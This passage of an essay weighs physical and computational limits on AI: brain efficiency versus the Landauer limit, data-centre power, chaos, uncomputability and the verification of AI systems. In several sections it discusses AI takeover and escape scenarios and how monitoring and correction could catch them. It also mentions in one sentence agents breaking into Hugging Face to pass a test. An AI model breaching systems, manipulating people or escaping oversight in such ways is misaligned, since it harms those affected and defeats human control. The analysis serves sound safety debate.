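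The total is 23 orders of magnitude on Earth and 32 with the whole Sun. Forethought calls its work a rough research note and says it is not very confident in the methods. The largest part of the Earth total is also the least certain, because no law of physics supports it. Its range of 9 to 15 orders of magnitude spans a factor of a million, and the comparison with people assumes that GPT-6 has learned about as much as one person, although language models know far more facts than anyone does. Effective compute is also different from ability. More computation barely helps with some problems, and progress may slow long before it reaches any of these limits.

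The energy figures are better founded, but they leave out anything people might do to prevent such growth. Humanity uses roughly 20 terawatts of power. Three thousand times that is about a third of the sunlight that strikes the Earth. An AI industry that used that much would leave much less for crops, so people would be in serious trouble well before this limit protected them.

We can also use the figure of 3 × 10^19 to check one scenario Roberts objects to. He quotes a magazine essay in which Yudkowsky asks readers to picture a hostile AI as an alien civilisation thinking at millions of times human speed. Eight billion minds with the computing power of a human brain, each running a million times faster, would perform 8 × 10^30 operations a second. At the Landauer limit this would take about 270 gigawatts, less than a tenth of the electricity the world generates now. Nobody knows how to build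 such computers, and perhaps nobody ever will, but the scenario is physically possible, and black holes have no bearing on it.

### Is the brain already near the limit?

Cannell argues that there is much less room than this. His *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* quotes Yudkowsky's claim that the brain is about half a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows. Yudkowsky reasoned that a neuron has to pump thousands of ions in and out of every stretch of its fibres before it can fire again.

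His number is easy to reproduce. A brain that performs 10^15 operations a second on 20 watts gets 5 × 10^13 operations from each joule. The Landauer limit allows about 3 × 10^19, which is 600,000 times more. This ratio depends heavily on how much computing the brain does. It would be 6,000 at 10^17 operations a second and 60 million at 10^13.

Cannell thinks the comparison is wrong because a brain's operations are not simple bit erasures. The Landauer limit at room temperature is about 0.018 electronvolts (one electronvolt is 1.6 × 10^−19 joules).

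Cannell says a computer needs about 1 electronvolt to hold a bit reliably, some fifty times the minimum of 0.018 electronvolts. Heat constantly jostles the computer's parts, and at the minimum energy a bit would flip about half the time.

A synapse multiplies a signal by a strength that can take many values. Cannell assumes that the more precise synapses are equivalent to 8-bit numbers, which have 256 levels. A current of *N* ions fluctuates at random by about √*N*, so telling 256 levels apart takes about 256², or 65,000, ions. Cannell estimates about 100,000 ions, at 0.1 electronvolts each.

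| | Electronvolts per operation |
|---|---|
| Landauer limit, ten erasures | 0.2 |
| Cannell's minimum for an 8-bit synapse | 10,000 |
| The brain, at 10^15 operations a second and 20 watts | 125,000 |

If Cannell's minimum is the right standard, the gap of 600,000 shrinks to about 12.

His last objection concerns wiring, which fills most of the brain and most of a computer chip. He treats a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long. Each tile receives the bit from its neighbour and passes it on, losing energy each time. Over a millimetre, the losses add up to 10 to 100 femtojoules per bit (a femtojoule is 10^−15 joules), and real chips fall in that range. From all this he concludes that the brain is probably within about a factor of ten of the limit for its size.

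### The replies and the prize contest

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (April 2023), by the pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil, answers each point. It accepts that a reliable bit needs a lot of energy to hold it in place but denies that a computer has to waste that energy when it erases the bit. The computer can recover most of the energy, and only the Landauer minimum must turn into heat. No physical law requires a computer to multiply using noisy currents, and a digital circuit could in principle multiply two 8-bit numbers using less than 0.32 electronvolts. Moving a bit along a wire doesn't erase it. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, and light or superconducting wires could carry signals with very little loss.

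DaemonicSigil mainly objects to the word "thermodynamic", because people rightly treat the laws of thermodynamics as close to certain. But if the brain is hard to beat because superconducting computers are impractical, that is an engineering limit, which an inventor might overcome.

Cannell replied that he had always meant only conventional computers, which throw away the energy of each bit and lose energy in their wires, as brains do. He agreed that he should say so every time. With that qualification, much of the disagreement goes away. The brain is hundreds of thousands of times less efficient than the Landauer limit allows, but may still be quite hard to improve on with current engineering methods.

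The physicist Jess Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain's computation is anywhere near Landauer's limit, according to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020). Biology sometimes uses billions of molecules to send about 5 bits. Experimenters have built devices that come close to the limit, but only for very special purposes.

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who at that stage sided with Cannell and had given a talk supporting his ideas, then offered a prize for checking them. In *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, he wrote that DaemonicSigil had retreated to the weaker claim that exotic reversible computers might escape the limits, a claim Gietelink Oldenziel found unconvincing.

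The contest changed his mind, mostly because of the wires. One entrant, spxtr, worked out an example with an ordinary coaxial cable, 100 metres long:

1. Put in 1 watt of signal at 5 gigahertz. By the manufacturer's figures, 0.094 watts come out and the other 0.906 turn into heat.
2. Allow for the random electrical noise of a cable at 100°C. A standard formula in information theory then gives a capacity of about 160 billion bits a second.
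3. Divide the heat by the number of bits and by the length in millimetres. The loss is about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre.

The cable loses less than a hundredth of the 10 femtojoules that Cannell had given as the theoretical minimum, and it uses no superconductors or reversible logic. That minimum is therefore not a law of physics. The cable is about as thick as a thumb, though, so it doesn't show that the microscopic wires on a chip could do as well.

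Steven Byrnes, a physicist, objected to the tile model. The voltage along a short wire on a chip rises everywhere at practically the same time. Neighbouring stretches of the wire never hold different bits, so there is nothing to copy between them and no reason to apply Landauer's argument to each nanometre separately.

Gietelink Oldenziel's *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) gave $150 prizes to Byrnes, DaemonicSigil and Ege Erdil. Gietelink Oldenziel had become "much more skeptical" of Cannell's position and thought the tile model was probably invalid. But he describes himself as a layman on these matters, and he awarded the prizes for new and substantial technical arguments, not for being right. Still, the cable calculation is simple enough for anyone to repeat, and Cannell's claim about wires looks wrong as he stated it, though his point that precise synapses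 need many ions doesn't depend on that claim.

### Efficiency does not limit size

In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023), Byrnes explains that he had put off the argument because he didn't see how it directly affected whether AI could destroy humanity. Others told Cannell more bluntly that even if nothing could compute more efficiently than a brain, a superintelligent AI could be a brain the size of a factory.

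A human brain has to fit in a skull and run on about 20 watts. In September 2026 the largest AI data centre was Colossus 2, which could draw about 946 megawatts, as much as 47 million brains. By November the New Carlisle site that Amazon runs for Anthropic had passed it, reaching about 1,037 megawatts, enough for 52 million brains, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

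By most estimates, these chips are less efficient than brains. But even if they needed a thousand times as much power as a brain for the same thinking, one site could still support about 50,000 human-level minds. Each mind would use 20 kilowatts, so its electricity would cost only two dollars an hour at ten cents a kilowatt-hour.

Nobody knows how to convert watts or operations into intelligence, so we shouldn't read too much into such figures. A commenter on the contest results pointed out that a person might take several minutes to multiply two long decimals. By that measure, a human brain performs less than a hundredth of an operation a second, far fewer than a pocket calculator. The 10^15 figure is an estimate of the computing power needed to reproduce a brain's abilities, but a machine with that much power and bad software might have hardly any of them.

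Cannell also argues that heat would stop an artificial brain from thinking very fast. He puts the brain's power at 10 watts and its top speed at about a thousand steps a second. A conventional computer of the same design running at a billion steps a second would need about 10 megawatts, and if it were the size of a brain, its surface would be hotter than the Sun's. Its builders could avoid this by spreading it over a large hall and pumping coolant through it. The distance would slow the machine down, because light travels only about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so a signal would need at least a hundred steps to cross a hall 30 metres wide. Even if every step had to wait for such a signal, the machine would run about ten thousand times faster than a brain. On Cannell's figures, New Carlisle could power about a hundred of these machines.

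Cannell expects AI to surpass people, and he agrees that reversible or quantum computers could eventually be more efficient than brains.

### Ceilings and speed

The brain-efficiency argument makes more sense as a claim about how fast AI will improve. Cannell was arguing against a scenario in which an AI not much smarter than humans rewrites its own code, becomes enormously more capable within days or hours on its existing hardware, and invents machinery that kills everyone. He reasons that if brains were six orders of magnitude less efficient than the practical limit, computers that had just caught up with them would still have six orders to gain. He equates that to about two decades of ordinary progress, which an AI might make in far less time. If brains are near the limit, computers will have made most of the possible gains by the time they catch up, and will improve slowly after that.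 He expects fairly smooth progress that is still "crazy transformative" and reaches its climax around 2048.

A slower rise would give people more time to notice and correct problems. But thermodynamics does little to slow an AI that rewrites its own code, since better code gets more out of the same chips without making them physically more efficient. For software, Cannell argues instead that evolution tuned the brain's learning as well as its hardware. He also says his view of the brain led him to predict correctly that AI would improve mainly through more computing power. He admits that this case is "softer and less quantitative". Forethought found that software has the most room for progress on Earth.

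Twelve orders of magnitude is about 40 doublings. If each took a month, they would be over in less than three and a half years, and if each took a year, they would last until the 2060s. Both rates are consistent with every limit described here, including the Landauer limit, which determines where improvement in ordinary chips must stop but not how soon they get there.

Hardware takes longer to expand because somebody has to build it. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, through both more chips and better ones. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes almost two years, and a 100,000-fold increase takes nearly ten. Shortages of power stations, chip factories and money are likely to slow this growth long before physics does. In the next few years these shortages may do more for safety than any law of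 nature, but a society that wanted to could remove most of them, and so could an AI that controlled enough factories.

Inefficiency also makes AI easier to monitor. A site that draws a gigawatt is hard to hide, so governments can find out who runs the largest systems and set conditions. In another comment on the contest, someone hoped that superhuman AI would need at least 10 kilowatts, which would put it out of reach of an individual working in a basement. Someone replied that a single rack in a data centre uses about that much. As chips improve, the power needed for a given ability will fall, and the Landauer limit is too low to keep AI easy to detect or out of an individual's reach. A computer operating at that limit could perform 10^15 operations a second on about 33 millionths of a watt.

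## What no mind can predict or solve

Physics allows computers far more powerful than brains, but even those could not answer some questions. The necessary data may be impossible to collect, there may be no method that always gives the answer, or every method may take too long. Several writers have argued that such limits would hinder an AI that tried to take over the world.

### Chaos and the price of foresight

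In 1814, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and so could predict the future with certainty. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that no real mind could come close, because many systems are chaotic, meaning that small errors in our knowledge of them grow exponentially.

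A game with decimals shows what this costs. Start with a number between 0 and 1. At each step, multiply it by ten and drop whatever is in front of the decimal point, so that 0.31415 becomes 0.1415 and then 0.415. Any error in the starting number also grows tenfold at each step. If we know the start to within *ε* and can tolerate an error of *Δ*, our forecast lasts

log₁₀(*Δ*/*ε*) steps.

If errors grow tenfold at each step, a prediction with a starting error of one millionth stays within a tolerance of 0.1 for five steps. Each further step requires measuring the start ten times more precisely, so a billion times more precision would add only nine steps.

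Pinball is a physical example. According to *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits one of the table's round bumpers. If we knew the position to within the width of an atom, about 10^−10 metres, our prediction would be off by up to 2.4 centimetres after twelve bounces, which is nearly the width of the ball. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from measuring position and momentum precisely enough to predict many more bounces.

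Heninger and Johnson note that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable. In the decimal game, for example, each digit comes up about a tenth of the time in the long run for almost any starting number, and nobody needs to know that number to predict this. They add that in some systems the statistics themselves change unpredictably.

### Problems without a workable method

A problem is *uncomputable* if no procedure gives the right answer in every case, even with unlimited time and memory. Turing found an example in 1936, now called the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a program, *H*, always got this right. We could then write a second program that runs *H* on the second program's own code and does the opposite of what *H* outputs. If the output is "stops", the second program runs forever, and if the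 output is "runs forever", it stops. *H* is wrong either way, so no such program can exist.

Other problems are *intractable*, meaning that a method exists but takes far too long on large cases, typically because the time grows exponentially with the size of the problem. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities. Most computer scientists believe that any method guaranteed to find it needs exponential time in the worst case, though nobody has proved this. One standard method takes about *n*² × 2^*n* steps for *n* cities, or about 400 million steps for 20 cities and 10^34 for 100. A computer doing 10^15 steps a second would need about 400 billion years to solve the 100-city case. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more cities in the same time.

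These results are about guarantees that cover every case, so they don't rule out solving particular large problems. In 2009, David Applegate and colleagues published a proof that they had found the shortest tour of 85,900 points, a problem that came from chip design. Their methods exploit regularities found in many real problems but not in the worst cases.

### Processes without a shortcut

If a 12-hour clock shows three o'clock, we can work out what it will show in a million hours without counting through them. Dividing a million by 12 leaves a remainder of 4, so the clock will show seven. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram argued that many processes allow no such shortcut. He calls a process *computationally irreducible* if nobody can learn its outcome with much less work than going through its steps.

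His best-known candidate is Rule 30, which, like Rule 110, updates a row of black and white cells. At each step, a cell takes its left neighbour's colour if the cell and its right neighbour are both white, and the opposite of that colour otherwise. Starting from a single black cell, the colours in the middle column look random. No one knows a quick way to find the millionth colour, but no one has proved that there isn't one.

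Irreducibility is a different obstacle from chaos. In Rule 30, we know the rule and the starting row exactly, so a faster computer gets the answer sooner. In a chaotic system like pinball, more computing power doesn't help once the measurements are too imprecise.

### Would an AI need impossible predictions?

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes a kind of story sometimes told among people who worry about AI. An AI confined to a computer says something that slightly changes your tone of voice with the next person you meet. This starts a chain of events that no human could follow and that ends with tiny factories killing everyone. AI Impacts calls such a plan ridiculous because the chain would be bound to pass through something chaotic, but acknowledges that few people's worries depend on this story.

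In a more serious version, an AI might manipulate a person by simulating them, trying thousands of sentences on the simulation, and saying whichever one worked. AI Impacts argues that parts of the brain behave chaotically, with prediction errors typically growing on a timescale of less than a second. Where that is so, even the best possible simulation would soon stop matching the real brain. This gives good reason to doubt that an AI could control a particular person precisely, but a swindler doesn't need such control, because he can send the same message to a million people and deal with the few hundred who answer.

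The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, apply the argument to strategy. They accept that AI will surpass people at engineering and hacking, where someone can judge each piece of work on its own. But they expect diminishing returns from superior intelligence in plans that take years and depend on many other agents, because nobody can predict well how such plans will turn out. They imagine a company run entirely by AI competing with one that has AI engineers and advisers but a human chief executive, and they doubt that the first would have an overwhelming advantage.

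As evidence, Barak and Edelman cite test scores from the Swedish army. Doctors scored higher on average than the chief executives of large companies, who earned three times as much. AI Impacts replies that executives may need other qualities, such as charisma, which would also explain these figures. It accepts that chaos reduces the benefit of extra intelligence, but thinks it unlikely that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligent AI.

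Barak and Edelman also assume in their comparison that the AI tools on the human side do what people want. They argue that a system with only short-term goals can't, by design, aim to take over the world. That may be true, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had only the short-term goal of passing a test.

### Kelly's case against superhuman AI

Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired* magazine, objects to what he calls "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress (Kelly, 2017). No one can cure ageing by reading all the existing papers and thinking hard, because the necessary experiments haven't been done, and those experiments must wait for cells to grow. A simulation can run faster than a real body only by leaving something out, so its builders still have to check it against real bodies.

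This is a sound objection to the idea of an AI that solves every problem in an afternoon, but it is less reassuring about an AI with years to work and access to laboratories. A model can also be very useful while leaving out nearly all the details. Astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead without simulating the rocks on the Moon. In a discussion of *You can't predict a game of pinball*, one commenter points out that people can design an mRNA vaccine in two days, although testing, manufacturing and approving it may take a year or more. Some of that time is spent making sure the vaccine is safe, a step that someone trying to do harm could skip.

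Kelly also argues that intelligence has many dimensions, that improving one tends to worsen another, and that every dimension must be finite. He asks what evidence we have that humans are not already at the maximum. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, an essay replying to him, grants that no mind can be infinitely intelligent or the best at everything. But it argues that a finite AI could be a major threat if it outperformed people at a fairly short list of relevant skills. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction in social groups, so an AI could lack many of our abilities without being any worse at engineering or strategy.

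In chess, at least, we know humans were not at the maximum. Kelly's expectation that AI systems would remain specialists also looks wrong now, since a single language model can write software, translate and discuss medicine. But he said he might be wrong and that the chance of a superhuman AI was "greater than zero", and he supported efforts to give AI values that match ours.

### Winning without perfect play

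Go has about 2 × 10^170 legal positions, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. No computer could examine them all, and nobody expects to find perfect play on a full-sized board. Yet in 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. It only had to find better moves than Lee did, and it could do that while ignoring almost all the possible continuations, because it used a neural network to pick out promising moves and judge positions.

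The same applies to conflict between people and AI, but the two sides may start with unequal resources. A commenter in the pinball discussion argues that even an infinitely intelligent Go player would lose to an average human who started with enough extra stones. People begin with all the factories, power stations and armies. This is a better argument for safety than chaos is, but it depends on people keeping those advantages. Another commenter replies that an AI "doesn't need to beat physics, it just needs to beat humans", and that many people are trying to give AI systems as many advantages as they can.

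*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* argues that if effective planning required predicting chaotic systems, humans couldn't plan either. People can plan because much of the world is regular enough to plan around. To show that an AI could do no better, someone would have to show that we have already found nearly all the useful regularities, which is hard to believe while science is still advancing. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* adds that a competent planner would choose plans that don't rely on predicting unpredictable things.

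### Correction in place of prediction

Someone who can keep observing and adjusting doesn't need to predict far ahead. Suppose we want the number in the decimal game to follow a planned course, and after every step we can measure it to within 0.001 and nudge it back. The remaining error grows to 0.01 by the next measurement, when we correct it again. We can stay within 0.01 for a hundred steps, or a million, without ever measuring more precisely. Without corrections, staying that close for a hundred steps would require knowing the starting number to 102 decimal places.

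Fusion researchers do something similar with the hot, turbulent gas inside a tokamak, a machine that confines it with magnetic fields. Left alone, the gas would escape within milliseconds, but fast control systems keep adjusting the fields to contain it. Good pinball players avoid the chaotic parts of the table by catching the ball on a flipper and aiming for ramps that return it safely. The writer Gwern claims, in a tweet quoted in the pinball discussion, that professionals can play for days without losing a ball.

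This reply to the chaos argument also implies a weakness for the AI, because a plan that needs constant correction needs constant access to information and the means to act. That gives people more chances to notice the AI and cut it off. Chaos makes a single, perfectly calculated move implausible, but it does little to rule out an AI that adapts faster than its opponents.

### Better forecasts of a chaotic atmosphere

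Weather forecasts can improve considerably even though the weather remains chaotic. The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that the US National Hurricane Center began using a DeepMind model in 2025. In a paper published in August 2026, DeepMind found that the model's three-day cyclone forecasts were as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. A week before Hurricane Isaias formed, the model also indicated that it could become a tropical cyclone.

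The model can generate 1,000 scenarios for each storm because nobody can know which one will happen. Individual models can still "wildly flip" a storm's predicted track from one run to the next, according to Dan Brown of the Hurricane Center. But an extra day of warning is enough to evacuate a town. In a conflict, a side that could predict events three days ahead would have an advantage over one that could predict only two, even if neither could predict a month ahead.

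Further ahead, forecasters usually predict averages, such as whether a week will be warmer than normal, rather than the weather on particular days. ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) describes an AI model that makes experimental forecasts up to six weeks ahead.

The two-week limit for detailed forecasts may be less certain than people often assume. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces it to a 1966 report that extrapolated from an early computer model. Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast, another DeepMind model, and adjusted the starting conditions of 732 forecasts for 2020 until each forecast came as close as possible to the weather that followed. This cut the average error at ten days by 86%, and in a smaller set of forecasts some skill lasted beyond 30 days.

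Nobody could have made these forecasts in advance, because the adjustments relied on knowing the later weather. The adjustments may also have compensated for GraphCast's own faults. When Vonich and Hakim put the adjusted starting conditions into a different model, the error fell by at most 21%. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting conditions alone and adjusted GraphCast itself, with similar improvements. The two-week limit may therefore be too low, but these experiments don't show how much further ahead a real forecaster could predict the weather.

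### Limits on checking an AI

The limits on prediction also apply to people trying to predict what an AI system will do. In 2021, Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used the halting problem to show that no procedure can always determine whether a program will cause harm. If we modify any harmless program to do something harmful as soon as it finishes, the new program causes harm only if the original one stops. A procedure that could always detect harm would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

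Some programs can still be proved safe. A checker can approve the programs it can verify and reject the rest, including some harmless ones. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that the core of an operating system, about 8,700 lines of code, did what its specification required. Barak and Edelman hope that AI tools will help people produce far more software with such proofs, which would make important systems harder for humans or AIs to break into.

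Proofs about large neural networks are much harder. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues showed that checking even simple properties of a common type of network is, in the worst case, as hard as a family of problems that computer scientists believe to be intractable. They were able to check properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each, but a large language model has billions of adjustable numbers. There is also no exact specification of "harm" to check such a model against.

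Testing can't cover every case either. If a model's vocabulary has 50,000 words and word fragments, there are about 10^94 possible inputs that are only 20 words or fragments long. In 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues reported training a program to search for weaknesses in KataGo, a superhuman Go program. Their program beat KataGo in more than 97% of games, although it was otherwise a poor Go player. Years of strong play had not revealed the weakness it exploited. People might find similar flaws in a dangerous AI and use them against it, but the systems they rely on for protection might have such flaws too.

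Engineers can make a system more predictable by letting it do less. Wolfram compares most present technology to a horse in a harness, which walks slowly in a straight line although it could gallop. Engineers limit systems to steps that people can readily foresee, which sacrifices much of what those systems could do. Developers who want an AI to find solutions that nobody has thought of can't also require that somebody foresee every step.

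People can also correct a system instead of predicting its behavior. They can monitor it, stop it when it misbehaves, and change it. They can save a copy of a program and rerun it under many conditions, which nobody can do with a human brain. But correction works only if it comes soon enough. If a program escaped and the number of copies doubled every hour, people would find two copies if they checked after an hour, but nearly 17 million if they checked after a day.
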